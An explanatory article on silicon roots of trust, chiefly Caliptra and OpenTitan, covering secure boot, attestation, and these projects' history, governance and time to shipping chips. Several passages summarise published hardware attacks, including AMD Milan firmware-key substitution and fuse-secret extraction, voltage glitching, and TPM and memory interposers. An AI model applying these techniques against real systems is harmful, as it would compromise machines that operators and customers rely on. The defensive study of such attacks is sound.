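# Caliptra and other open-source silicon roots of trust, and how long they take to reach shipping chips

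## What a root of trust does inside a chip

A root of trust is a small block of hardware, containing unchangeable code, that every later security check on a device depends on. It checks a chip's firmware at start-up and signs a record of what the chip is running, so that others can check it remotely. AMD has built one into its processors since 2013 and, as is usual in the industry, keeps most of the design secret. In October 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra through the Open Compute Project. Caliptra is a published design for the same job, meant for CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives. OpenTitan is an older open project for a separate security chip.

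In a server with one CPU, one AI accelerator and one storage drive, the main chip in each component is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines processors, memory controllers and other blocks on one piece of silicon. Each SoC runs its own firmware, so a trustworthy CPU does not make the drive trustworthy. Even a hard disk controller may have a separate microcontroller, so a single machine may need several independent roots of trust, according to TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks*.

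### Why attackers go after firmware

Firmware is software stored in a device's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. It runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and evade ordinary security tools. This threat motivates *Firmware Resiliency*, part of the specification for OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for server roots of trust.

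A flaw made public in October 2026 affects EDK II, the open code from which most server makers build their boot firmware, and is rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's account that an attacker can use the flaw to run code before the operating system and the firmware's own defences start. That code runs only once, but it can install other code that runs at every boot. Attackers can also target the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small processor that manages a server remotely. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in these controllers in August 2026 and counted 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. An attacker who controls the BMC can often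 overwrite the flash memory that holds the CPU's firmware.

Software cannot reliably check itself. If the drive's firmware contains a routine that inspects the firmware, whoever replaces the firmware also replaces the routine, and the new routine can return the old result. Moving the check to an earlier program doesn't help if an attacker can replace that program too, so the first check has to run from code that nobody can rewrite.

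### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

When the server's CPU powers on, its root of trust runs a short program from ROM, memory that can't be changed after manufacture. The program copies the next piece of firmware from a flash chip on the circuit board. It computes a cryptographic hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes, and checks the manufacturer's digital signature. The public key for that check is stored in the ROM or in fuses, which are one-time-writable memory on the chip (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, *MJOLNIR*, 2026). If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. This process is called **secure boot**. The accelerator and the drive each go through it with their own firmware and keys.

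A valid signature shows who issued the firmware, but not whether it is current. An old version with a publicly known vulnerability still has a valid signature. Designers can block rollbacks to such versions by storing a minimum version number in fuses, though not every chip has this protection at every stage. Secure boot also happens entirely on the machine, so a customer renting the server learns nothing from it.

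**Measured boot** adds a record. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and deposits the hash, called a measurement, where later software cannot erase it. In a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard type of security chip, that place is a register that software can extend but not set freely:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A compromised bootloader can add further measurements, but it cannot find an input that returns the register to its value for a clean boot. The bootloader also cannot hide, because the preceding stage has already recorded it. The record should include settings as well as code. The Caliptra specification requires measurement of debug features, because an open debug port can expose a customer's data even when all the firmware is genuine. The Open Compute Project (2024) released version 1.0 of the specification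 in March of that year.

**Attestation** lets a remote party, the verifier, check the root of trust's measurements, which are signed with a key unique to that chip. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chip manufacturer's certificates, that the measurement matches a reference value it already trusts, and that the report contains the random number (a nonce) it has just sent. Without the nonce, an attacker could replay a report from before the compromise. Under DICE, the method Caliptra follows, the chip derives its keys from a hardware secret and the firmware hashes, so altering the firmware changes the keys.

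Suppose the example server's accelerator starts with the outdated firmware. Secure boot may let it through because its signature is valid, but its measurement will not match the value the verifier expects, and the customer can decline to use the machine. The customer needs evidence from all three chips to cover the whole server. Some services combine these reports. Intel's can verify a protected virtual machine on an Intel CPU together with Nvidia GPUs, according to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026). Attestation does not assess the firmware's quality, so firmware with an undiscovered bug still passes if its measurement matches.

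A company that runs a valuable AI model in someone else's data centre must let the accelerator handle the decrypted weights, and malicious firmware on the accelerator could copy them. If the accelerator can prove what it is running, the company can withhold the decryption key until it has verified the proof.

### Why the first code and the first secret sit in hardware

The first code a chip runs is kept in ROM because no earlier code can check it. Manufacturers also burn a secret into each chip's fuses. If the chip kept its identity key in the flash on the circuit board, anyone with a cheap flash programmer could copy the key and impersonate the chip from another machine. On AMD's server processors, the ROM code reads the secret early in the boot and then closes a hardware latch. Any later attempt to read the fuses returns zeros until the next power cycle.

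The drawback is that a mistake in the ROM is permanent. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of hardware threats, gives the example of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. A buffer overflow in its boot ROM let people bypass the firmware check, and the only fix was to make new consoles with corrected chips. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that in June 2026 researchers at Paradigm Shift described a boot ROM attack on those chips that requires physical access but that no operating system update can fully correct. Designers can make part of a ROM patchable, but the code that verifies the patches has to stay fixed.

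A recent attack on AMD's "Milan" server processors shows how far a firmware update can make up for a bad ROM. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that the Milan ROM verifies the signature on encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result. An attacker who substitutes a different decryption key can turn properly signed firmware into garbage. The search for a key that makes the first four bytes of the garbage a jump instruction takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes, and the jump leads to code that the attacker has left in the chip's memory. (The attacker also needs a key stored in the ROM, but that key is the same in every Milan chip.)

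AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021 and could not change the ROM, so it relied on attestation. The signing key on these chips depends on the firmware's version number through a chain of hashes. The fused secret is s₂₅₅, each lower value is sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ), and firmware of version v gets a key derived from sᵥ. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, old firmware cannot compute the key of newer firmware. An attacker can still downgrade the firmware and take over the chip, but its attestation reports will carry the old version number, and a verifier that checks it will reject them.

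That defence depends on the fused secret staying secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it. The latch stops software from reading the fuses but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin blow one bit of the secret, restart the machine and compare the signing key with the previous one. If the key has changed, the bit was a 0; if not, it was already a 1. After 256 rounds they have the whole secret and can forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

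AMD's May 2026 security bulletin, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, calls the boot attack a legacy issue, mitigated in 2021 and impossible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin's finding that the flaw is permanently exploitable can also be true, because the chip will still accept the older firmware if an attacker reinstalls it. The bulletin does not address the theft of the fused secret. AMD told the researchers in April that one of its experts saw no need to act on the theft, since that attack depends on the earlier flaw. This reply seems weak because the earlier flaw is in the ROM. AMD's newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs check the decrypted firmware, so they do not have the boot flaw.

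### Separate chip or built-in block

A **discrete** root of trust is a separate security chip on the circuit board, while an **integrated** one is a block inside the processor it protects. The choice may matter little against a purely remote attacker, but it matters a good deal when the attacker can touch the board. In a data centre, that attacker could be a technician or anyone who handled the machine on its way there.

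The weak point of a discrete chip is the wiring. Measurements travel from the CPU to a TPM over a simple serial bus, and an attacker can insert a small device, called an interposer, into that connection. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from the industry body behind the TPM standard, describes possible attacks. The interposer can replace the measurement of a malicious kernel with the expected one. It can also send the real measurements to a fake TPM, feed false ones to the genuine chip, and reconnect the genuine chip once the malicious software is running. The equipment costs less than $30, according to the abstract of a Google engineer's talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference (2022). Physical access is not always necessary, because some boards already have a programmable logic chip on that bus, which an attacker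 may be able to take over remotely.

Some discrete chips inspect the processor's firmware in flash before letting the processor start. An interposer can defeat this check too, by supplying genuine firmware for the inspection and something else to the processor.

An integrated root of trust keeps its measurements inside the chip package, so an attacker has no exposed wire to cut into. The attacker can still change the contents of the external flash, but the integrated block will reject the altered firmware or record its hash. The Trusted Computing Group's defense against interposers combines an integrated root of trust with a discrete TPM. The integrated block measures the early firmware and the TPM's identity, so a remote verifier can detect a swapped TPM.

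A root of trust built into a larger chip can still be attacked through the power supplied by the board. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) attached a microcontroller costing about $30 to the voltage regulator of AMD server CPUs. They briefly lowered the voltage while the ROM was checking a key, which made it accept their key in place of AMD's. This worked on all three processor generations that supported AMD's memory encryption at the time. They also extracted keys that let them fake attestation reports later, without physical access to the machine under attack.

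The processor's main memory is also exposed, even when a root of trust measures every piece of firmware correctly. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place an interposer between the memory modules and their slots. Server CPUs can encrypt a customer's memory, but current designs always turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and both attacks exploit this to extract secrets. Researchers used TEE.fail to obtain a key that Intel's attestation depends on.

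### What "open" covers

Engineers describe a digital chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between storage elements on each clock cycle. Software tools then turn that code into circuits. A reusable piece of a design is called an IP (intellectual property) block. Companies license many of the blocks in their chips from others and see little or none of the source code.

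Caliptra and OpenTitan are open in the sense that anyone can read their specifications, RTL, ROM code and firmware. Caliptra's RTL and firmware are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The specification calls for integrators (companies that build the block into their own chips) to use the code unmodified. Because the code is public, outsiders can look for mistakes before a chip is manufactured. By contrast, Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's hardware to discover that its fuses lacked write protection. When AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, an outside researcher soon found several flaws in it.

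A chip built from an open design is still locked when the buyer gets it. Caliptra runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and the manufacturer keeps the signing key. Each chip's fused secret also stays private.

Much of the engineering also stays closed. The Caliptra specification leaves out the factory's own circuit designs, analogue parts, physical countermeasures, testing after manufacture, and certification. Several of these directly affect how well a chip resists the attacks above. For example, the specification treats voltage glitching as a threat but only recommends countermeasures, so two chips with identical Caliptra code could differ considerably in how well they resist it.

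The rest of the SoC is usually proprietary, and in Caliptra's simpler configuration that includes the ROM code that measures the chip's other firmware and passes the results to Caliptra. If that code omits something, Caliptra will put a valid signature on an incomplete record. Customers also cannot easily confirm that the circuits in a finished chip match the published RTL, so they still depend on the manufacturer, or on an auditor with access to the closed parts, to check this.

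## Separate security chips and OpenTitan, 2017 to 2026

Before Caliptra, the largest cloud companies protected their servers with separate security chips on the circuit board. Google began in 2009 with ready-made roots of trust from outside suppliers. By 2014 it had decided to design its own because the suppliers shared little or none of their source code and their parts were becoming a poor fit in size, function and cost, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Google designed Titan, a low-power microcontroller, for its data centres and presented it publicly in 2017. It installs Titan in servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025).

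Titan sits between a server's boot flash and the chips that read from it. When the machine powers on, Titan checks its own firmware, then holds the rest of the server in reset until it has checked the signature on the flash contents. Microsoft announced a similar chip, Project Cerberus, in November 2017 and contributed the specification to the Open Compute Project. Cerberus intercepts the processor's reads and writes to flash, compares the firmware with a signed list of permitted versions, and can restore a good copy if the check fails. Microsoft also defined a protocol that lets a Cerberus chip on the motherboard request measurements from chips on add-in cards.

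Both designs monitor the processor from outside. They can establish that the flash holds approved firmware, but they can't confirm that the processor ran it. A server processor has its own ROM, fuses and internal memory, which an external chip can't read directly. If someone has left a debug port open inside the processor, the flash looks the same. Google's wider security design allows for this kind of failure. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes measures to identify and isolate a chip that an attacker has compromised in a running machine. By 2022 Google and Microsoft each wanted some form of root of trust within the silicon itself, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*.

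Titan was also a closed design, so customers had to trust Google's description of how the chip worked. OpenTitan addressed this problem first.

### Who built OpenTitan

Dominic Rizzo, then a Google employee, started working on the idea for OpenTitan around 2015. He told The Stack, in *Commercial production of OpenTitan is a RISC-V landmark*, that he wanted to build a security chip on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a licence fee, and was frustrated by the quality of existing open chip designs. The project began in 2018, and lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of the University of Cambridge, launched it publicly on 5 November 2019. The engineers wrote OpenTitan from scratch, so despite its name it is not Titan's source code.

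lowRISC hosts the project. It maintains the legal framework that protects users against intellectual property claims, runs the governing board and technical committee, and employs engineers who verify the design. The money and much of the engineering came from the coalition's members. By early 2024 there were nine: Google, the Taiwanese chipmakers Nuvoton and Winbond, the storage companies Seagate and Western Digital, the security company Giesecke+Devrient, the university ETH Zurich, and two start-ups, Rivos and zeroRISC. Rizzo had left Google to run zeroRISC, which sells services built on OpenTitan.

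Anyone may use the published design under the Apache 2.0 licence, but making a chip also requires circuits that generate randomness, sensors that detect tampering and the factory's memory blocks, all of which are usually proprietary, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*. lowRISC also gives its members private integration guides, checklists and certification documents from the first OpenTitan chips. In January 2026 it introduced cheaper membership tiers to give start-ups and universities access to this material, as it explained in *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable*.

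### How Earl Grey works

The coalition's first design, Earl Grey, is a complete discrete root of trust that can also serve as a TPM. It contains two copies of its processor, a small 32-bit RISC-V core called Ibex. Both execute the same instructions, the second slightly behind the first, and a circuit raises an alarm if their results differ. This makes voltage glitching harder, because a single glitch hits the two copies at different points in the program. The chip also deliberately varies the timing of its main clock, nominally 100 MHz, so that a glitch is harder to aim at a particular instruction. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip scrambles the contents and addresses of its memory and stores cryptographic seeds and a record of its lifecycle stage in fuses.

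When Earl Grey boots, its ROM checks the signature on ROM_EXT, the first code that anyone can change after manufacture. The company that issued the chip signs ROM_EXT, which is stored in the chip's flash memory. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's signature on the first piece of the owner's software. The designers put the more complicated work into ROM_EXT because they can fix mistakes there with an update.

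The separation between issuer and owner makes **ownership transfer** possible. With many security chips, the manufacturer must co-sign the buyer's firmware, so the buyer can't ship an urgent fix until the manufacturer approves it. Earl Grey keeps the owner's public keys in a replaceable record in flash. To hand over a chip, the current owner signs an unlock command, then the new owner installs a record containing its own keys and signs an activation command. ROM_EXT then accepts only the new owner's software. The chip also replaces one of the secrets from which it derives the owner's keys, so the new owner can't recover data that the old one protected. The buyer still doesn't have full control, because the issuer must sign ROM_EXT.

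### Post-quantum secure boot

A large enough quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most chips check at boot. A ROM that accepts only those signatures would then offer no protection against forged firmware, and nobody could update it. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* reports that the OpenTitan engineers therefore put a complete verifier for SPHINCS+, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, into Earl Grey's ROM. They did so before the June 2023 tape-out. The US standards agency NIST standardised the scheme as SLH-DSA in August 2024.

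The security of SLH-DSA depends only on the strength of a hash function, which makes it a cautious choice for code that has to last. Its public key can be as short as 32 bytes, so it fits easily in ROM or fuses. Its signatures are large, at least 7,856 bytes in the original standard, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. This is partly because each key can safely sign up to 2⁶⁴ messages, far more than any firmware team will release. Newer variants allow fewer signatures per key and produce smaller ones. *Future of PQC on OpenTitan* explains that the SLH-DSA check is an option set at manufacture, so a device with an OpenTitan chip may not have post-quantum secure boot switched on.

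Attestation is harder to upgrade because signing a report involves a secret key, which an attacker may be able to recover by measuring the chip's power use, whereas checking a firmware signature involves only public data. The main candidates for quantum-resistant signing and key exchange, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, belong to a different mathematical family, lattice cryptography. Using software alone to protect lattice algorithms against power measurements makes them about 100 times slower, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography*. New circuits reduce the slowdown to under 30%, but the project approved them in December 2025, too late for the first chip.

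### The work behind the design

OpenTitan's code had 2,500 commits (individual recorded changes) when the project launched in 2019. By the summer of 2023, when the engineers froze Earl Grey's RTL, it had over 20,000 from more than 165 contributors, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's RTL Freeze Leveraging Transparency to Create Trustworthy Computing*. The frozen chip had 34 distinct blocks. By March 2026 the project had 29,200 commits and at least 275 contributors, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). The average was roughly 410 commits a month before the freeze and 280 a month after it. Much work evidently remained after the freeze, although the later commits also include work on other OpenTitan designs.

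Most of this effort went towards finding mistakes before manufacture. The project runs more than 40,000 simulated tests a night, several nights a week. Google says these tests exercise more than 90% of the design's source code (code coverage) and reach more than 90% of the situations on the engineers' own list (functional coverage). Both figures are respectable for a commercial chip, but neither measures how many bugs remain, and functional coverage doesn't account for situations the engineers didn't think to list.

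### From tape-out to Chromebooks

| Milestone for Earl Grey | Date | Months since previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch of OpenTitan | November 2019 | – |
| Tape-out | June 2023 | 43 |
| "Commercial availability" | February 2024 | 8 |
| Production fabrication announced | February 2025 | 12 |
| Chromebook shipments announced | March 2026 | 13 |

The whole journey took 76 months, or six years and four months, and the private work in 2018 and 2019 came on top of that. Design took more than half of the time. Even so, 33 months passed between tape-out and the announcement of a product that a consumer could buy. (The official timeline on OpenTitan's website dates the tape-out to November 2023. This looks like a labelling mistake, since the entry describes the early release of a different design, and lowRISC gave June as the date in 2024.)

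In February 2024, lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) announced that the design was commercially available and that validated chips existed. On the same day, zeroRISC (2024) said customers could get the chips through an early access programme that it ran with Nuvoton. A year later, Google called the 2024 chips engineering samples. Customers could use such samples to test the design and start writing software, but Nuvoton was not yet producing the chip in volume.

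Nobody involved has published a full explanation of the next two years, but the announcements show some of the remaining work. lowRISC was already planning an updated version of Earl Grey in February 2024. That May, Nuvoton (2024) announced that Google's ChromeOS team planned to adopt the chip. When production began in February 2025, Google had not yet released the reference application firmware or the reference software for loading keys and identities into new chips. Larger volumes were due that spring. The chips then had to go into new laptop models, which have their own schedules. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, also tested the samples and the production silicon.

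Google had expected the first Chromebooks with the chip in 2025 and announced on 4 March 2026 that they were on sale, so the delay was probably only months. Most of the wait after February 2024 was ordinary product development, which the phrase "commercial availability" had obscured.

The chip still isn't on general sale. Google said in its 2026 announcement that readers can buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or manufacture it themselves, but lowRISC describes the existing chips as "not open-market parts". Ran Klier, a product marketing director at Nuvoton, told The Stack in 2025 that selling to a wider market would take much more work on services and support. Realtek, a large Taiwanese chip company, may get there first. It joined the coalition in 2026 to develop discrete roots of trust, according to lowRISC's *Newsroom*.

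### Has OpenTitan reached Google's data centres?

In February 2025 Google expected data-centre use to follow shortly after the Chromebooks. In March 2026 its engineers were still getting the chip working in data centres, and Google expected to deploy it there later in the year. As of early December 2026, neither Google nor lowRISC appears to have announced this deployment.

lowRISC's current description of the project is the best evidence that Google's servers contain the chip. In it, lowRISC says that Nuvoton's chips are in several Google "products and services". The description dates from August 2026 or later, since it includes a design that lowRISC announced that month. "Services" may well mean Google's cloud, but lowRISC does not specify. Its wording has also been premature before. Early in 2026 lowRISC's home page described OpenTitan as in production for data centres, weeks before Google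 described that deployment as unfinished. Some Google servers may well contain the chip by now, but public sources don't confirm this or show how many do.

### Darjeeling, the integrated version

Earl Grey is still a separate chip, with the same blind spots as Titan and Cerberus. Darjeeling is the OpenTitan version designed to be built into a larger processor. According to its datasheet, it can serve a whole SoC, a whole machine or a single chiplet, one of the smaller pieces of silicon that manufacturers join in one package. Rivos, which was developing RISC-V server chips for AI work, planned to put a copy in each chiplet so the chiplets could verify one another.

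lowRISC and zeroRISC published an early release in November 2023, five months after Earl Grey's tape-out, as lowRISC's *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (2023) records. The speed came from reusing Earl Grey's blocks. The finished version took longer. zeroRISC expected a production release in 2024, but Ciani and colleagues still described Darjeeling as unfinished that year. In October 2025 Rivos announced that it had loaded keys and identities into chips containing Darjeeling during production. This is good evidence that the silicon exists, though not that any customer is using it.

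The same month, Meta signed an agreement to buy Rivos, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Meta. SemiAnalysis later reported that Meta's managers had split the start-up's engineers among their own teams, leaving little of the company intact. lowRISC counts Darjeeling as commercially adopted in server SoCs but names only Rivos as an adopter. If Meta has abandoned Rivos's chip, Darjeeling may have no server deployment. Another integrated design, Chai, was due to follow with support for external flash, but lowRISC no longer lists it among its available designs.

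### The second generation and the link to Caliptra

*OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, published by lowRISC in July 2026, announces a successor to the discrete chip. Earl Grey 2 will have circuits for lattice algorithms, which the first chip lacks, and Google intends to use these algorithms for both secure boot and attestation. It will also have optional support for CHERI, which attaches limits to each memory pointer in hardware, so that if a bug makes the firmware read beyond the end of a buffer, the processor stops the access. I3C, a faster connection, will help in data centres, and a newer manufacturing process should keep the chip about the same size despite the additions.

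Design work will continue through the first half of 2027, and lowRISC has not announced a shipping date. If tape-out came in mid-2027 and the next steps took as long as they did for Earl Grey, products would arrive in early 2030. They will probably arrive sooner, because the team now has a working chip, a manufacturer and a customer. But a product before 2028 would require a far faster schedule than Earl Grey's.

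lowRISC is also developing a much smaller integrated design, Peppermint, for wearables and microcontrollers, which it announced in *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). Size matters a lot in such devices. When Ciani and colleagues fitted an adapted Earl Grey into a small research SoC, it took up 1.7 of the chip's 7.28 square millimetres. On a server processor, which can measure several hundred square millimetres, the same block would hardly be noticeable.

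OpenTitan's widest effect on data centres may come through Caliptra, because a processor company that uses Caliptra can ship parts of OpenTitan without buying an OpenTitan chip. The two projects have separate designs and governance, but Caliptra incorporates what lowRISC calls a considerable amount of OpenTitan's IP, including circuits for generating random numbers. Caliptra's designers could therefore start with blocks that the OpenTitan team had already spent years testing. lowRISC also contributed engineering work to Caliptra's first release, according to lowRISC's *History*.

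## The founding of Caliptra in 2022 and its first targets

Titan and Cerberus could check the firmware in a server's flash, but the chips that ran the firmware had no common way to report their own state. The Caliptra project's 2023 presentation at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, gives the example of a server whose CPU, BMC, accelerator and network card have different kinds of root of trust, or none at all. Microsoft's attestation service still has to combine their reports into one answer for the customer. The presentation calls this variety a massive drain on operations and customer experience.

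A better chip on the motherboard would still have had the same blind spots as Titan and Cerberus. Those blind spots mattered more as cloud companies began to sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect a customer's data even from the cloud company's own administrators. When the Open Compute Project introduced Caliptra, it said that confidential computing requires each chip to prove that it is trustworthy. In *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, Russinovich gave Microsoft's reasons for Caliptra, including the growth of edge computing. Servers outside large data centres are easier for an attacker to reach, so they need stronger protection against physical attacks.

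There was also a commercial reason, since a chipmaker would much rather build one block for all its customers than a different one for each. Google and Microsoft wanted different roots of trust in the chips they designed and in those they bought, and SemiAnalysis understood that AMD had brought the two companies together. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, told reporters that the industry had been heading for several "bifurcated solutions", according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022).

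### The announcement and the first code

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra (Spanish for "root tip") on 18 October 2022 at the Open Compute Project's summit in San Jose. Facebook had started the project in 2011 to share designs for data-centre hardware. The project released version 0.5 of the Caliptra specification for comment. Version 1.0 was to add a full functional description, programming interfaces for attestation and for services inside the SoC, and reference RTL and firmware.

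It is less clear how much code was public that day. In the announcement, Papermaster described version 0.5 of the RTL as available through the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation. But the same day, in Google's *Announcing open innovations for a new era of systems design*, Ranganathan (2022) wrote that initial code would follow "in the coming months", and Russinovich also used the future tense for the RTL. The Hot Chips presentation later dated the open-sourcing to 18 October. The companies most likely published a draft specification in October, with at most some early RTL.

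According to *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* (Shah, 2022), engineers could test version 0.5 on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. They did not yet have a design to put in a product. The Hot Chips presentation scheduled the RTL and ROM for release in August 2023, with the remaining firmware to follow. Measuring Caliptra's time to silicon from October 2022 therefore means counting from a draft, at least ten months before the design itself was released.

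### Why the founders kept it small

The founders limited Caliptra to a few functions. According to the Caliptra specification, a narrow design helps the industry agree, suits more kinds of chips and is more feasible to publish as open source. The first design needed no peripherals of its own and could only respond to requests from the rest of the SoC, which made it easier to fit into chips as different as a CPU and a drive controller.

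An engineer on the Caliptra project told SemiAnalysis that the block would take up well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre-class manufacturing process. That is less than 0.25% of the area of a 400-square-millimetre server processor.

Bryan Kelly, a hardware security architect at Microsoft, wanted Caliptra to stay "very clean and lean" for security reasons. In his experience, good security technologies get worse over time because managers keep adding other good ideas to them. Every feature inside the protected boundary adds code that an attacker can probe.

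The small scope also suited companies that keep most of their chip designs secret. The Hot Chips presentation compares Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room but not how the room is decorated. A chipmaker can publish Caliptra's design and keep the rest of the chip private, and auditors have much less to examine. A company like Nvidia can agree to this far more easily than to opening up a GPU.

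The specification covers all server-class chips in a data centre but gives "critical priority" to those that handle customers' unencrypted data. Within that group, CPUs come before accelerators and smart network cards. Hard drives, BMCs and memory modules were to follow over time, which makes sense because a drive that receives only encrypted data can leak less. AI accelerators were thus part of the plan from early on, and Caliptra's project page now lists TPUs, Google's AI chips, among the targets.

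Shah noted that version 0.5 did not cover attacks by quantum computers. Version 1.0 still excluded them from its threat model, with a promise to remove the exclusion soon.

### Measurement inside the chip, repair outside it

Under NIST's guideline on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, a device should protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect corruption and recover from it. Cerberus does some of each. Caliptra's founders divided the work according to what an attacker with physical access could defeat.

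Caliptra's founders put detection inside the processor because an interposer can fool an external chip. Caliptra checks its own firmware there and gives the rest of the SoC a trustworthy place to store and sign its measurements. Someone with physical access to the board can block updates or recovery wherever the responsible circuit sits, for example by disconnecting the flash, so the specification concludes that leaving both to an external chip gives up no security. The founders therefore expected Caliptra to work alongside chips such as Titan and Cerberus, which would still repair damaged servers.

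This argument is convincing for physical attackers but weaker for remote ones. A remote attacker who corrupts a drive's firmware can't disconnect anything, so recovery is worth having. A server with Caliptra and no external security chip could prove that its firmware was wrong but couldn't fix it. The founders accepted this dependence on an external chip to keep the block simpler, and version 2.0 later added recovery to the larger Caliptra package.

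The division of work between Caliptra and the host chip also changed during drafting. In 2022, SemiAnalysis wrote that the SoC's own boot ROM would still control firmware loading in existing designs, while in new designs Caliptra would start first and control the order in which the rest of the chip started. Security Boulevard wrote that version 0.5 required Caliptra to boot the SoC and measure the code it loads, which matches the plan for new designs. Version 1.0 instead requires the SoC to measure its own code and send the results to Caliptra. A chipmaker can adopt this version with fewer changes to its boot process, but the customer has to trust more of the chipmaker's private code.

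### No private versions of the firmware

Caliptra's founders ruled out customisation, although chipmakers usually like to customise the blocks they put in their products. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, a product security director at AMD, said Caliptra was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'", and Kelly said the firmware had to be open source, with no proprietary forks (separately maintained versions).

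The chip's owner, such as a cloud company, can require its own signature as well as the manufacturer's, so that the chip runs only versions the owner has approved. Kelly argued that neither signature entitles a company to add private code.

The rule makes attestation more useful, because the firmware hash in a report is informative only if somebody knows which code it stands for. If every chipmaker runs the published code, outside experts can review it once for many products. A customer whose chipmaker runs a private fork has a valid signature on code that perhaps only the chipmaker has read. Companies that share a code base also don't each have to find and fix the same mistakes.

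Because the code is shared, a serious bug could affect CPUs, accelerators and drives from several companies at once, whereas with separate designs an attacker would have to find a different flaw in each. The founders judged that wider review justified this risk. That seems reasonable given how long the flaws in AMD's closed design went unnoticed, but it makes the quality of the review very important.

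### Who controls Caliptra

On 13 December 2022 Caliptra joined the CHIPS Alliance, which took on the RTL, tests and firmware, while the specification stayed with the Open Compute Project (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). The alliance already hosted VeeR, the open RISC-V processor core inside Caliptra. Google and AMD were already members. Microsoft joined at the same time at the Platinum level, and Nvidia at the lower Silver level.

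Each Platinum member of the CHIPS Alliance appoints a voting representative to the alliance's technical council, but Caliptra has a separate technical committee made up of the four founding companies. According to slides the project published in 2025, this committee settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and also decides on governance and trademark licensing. If each founder has one vote, three of the four must agree, so no single company can block a change, and Google and Microsoft, the two big cloud buyers, need the support of at least one of the chipmakers to pass one.

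Other companies can take part but have no vote on that committee. Anyone may attend the working group's meetings, and contributors sign a free agreement that licenses their work to the project. According to the 2023 Hot Chips presentation, participants no longer needed to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which suggests that much of the early design discussion was private.

Outsiders can submit small changes directly. For large changes, Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process* first requires a written proposal that covers the reasons, the alternatives, a test plan and who will maintain the feature. Large changes include any new hardware component and any change to the boot process, the commands or the security posture. Contributors may start writing code while they wait, but the project won't merge it until the committee approves the proposal. Representatives of the founding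 companies then run the tests, some of which use proprietary design tools. A small chipmaker can read everything and build a product from it, but the founders decide how the design changes.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the code and sell the result without publishing the changes, so the founders can't use it to enforce the rule against forks, but they can use the Caliptra name. CHIPS Alliance's *Additional Resources* lists a trademark policy, a trademark audit process and guidelines for a "Caliptra Compliant" brand. A manufacturer must pass the audit before it can say that a product uses Caliptra, according to *Caliptra™ Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a webinar page from the test equipment company Keysight.

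A company that changes the code, or doesn't want to pay for an audit, can still ship the block without using the Caliptra name, which makes it harder to count the chips that contain it. A public claim that follows the trademark rules is backed by an audit, but the absence of a claim is only weak evidence that a company's chips don't contain the code.

### The targets reported in 2022

The founders' official statements did not name a product or a date. AMD promised to remain "an active participant", and Nvidia spoke in general terms about making security consistent across devices. Shah reported that executives from Microsoft and Google did not say at the press briefing whether or when they would use Caliptra in their cloud services.

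The specific targets come from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter that spoke to several engineers at the October summit. It reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. It gave no date for Nvidia, although it said in its subtitle that Caliptra would be in every chip from all four companies.

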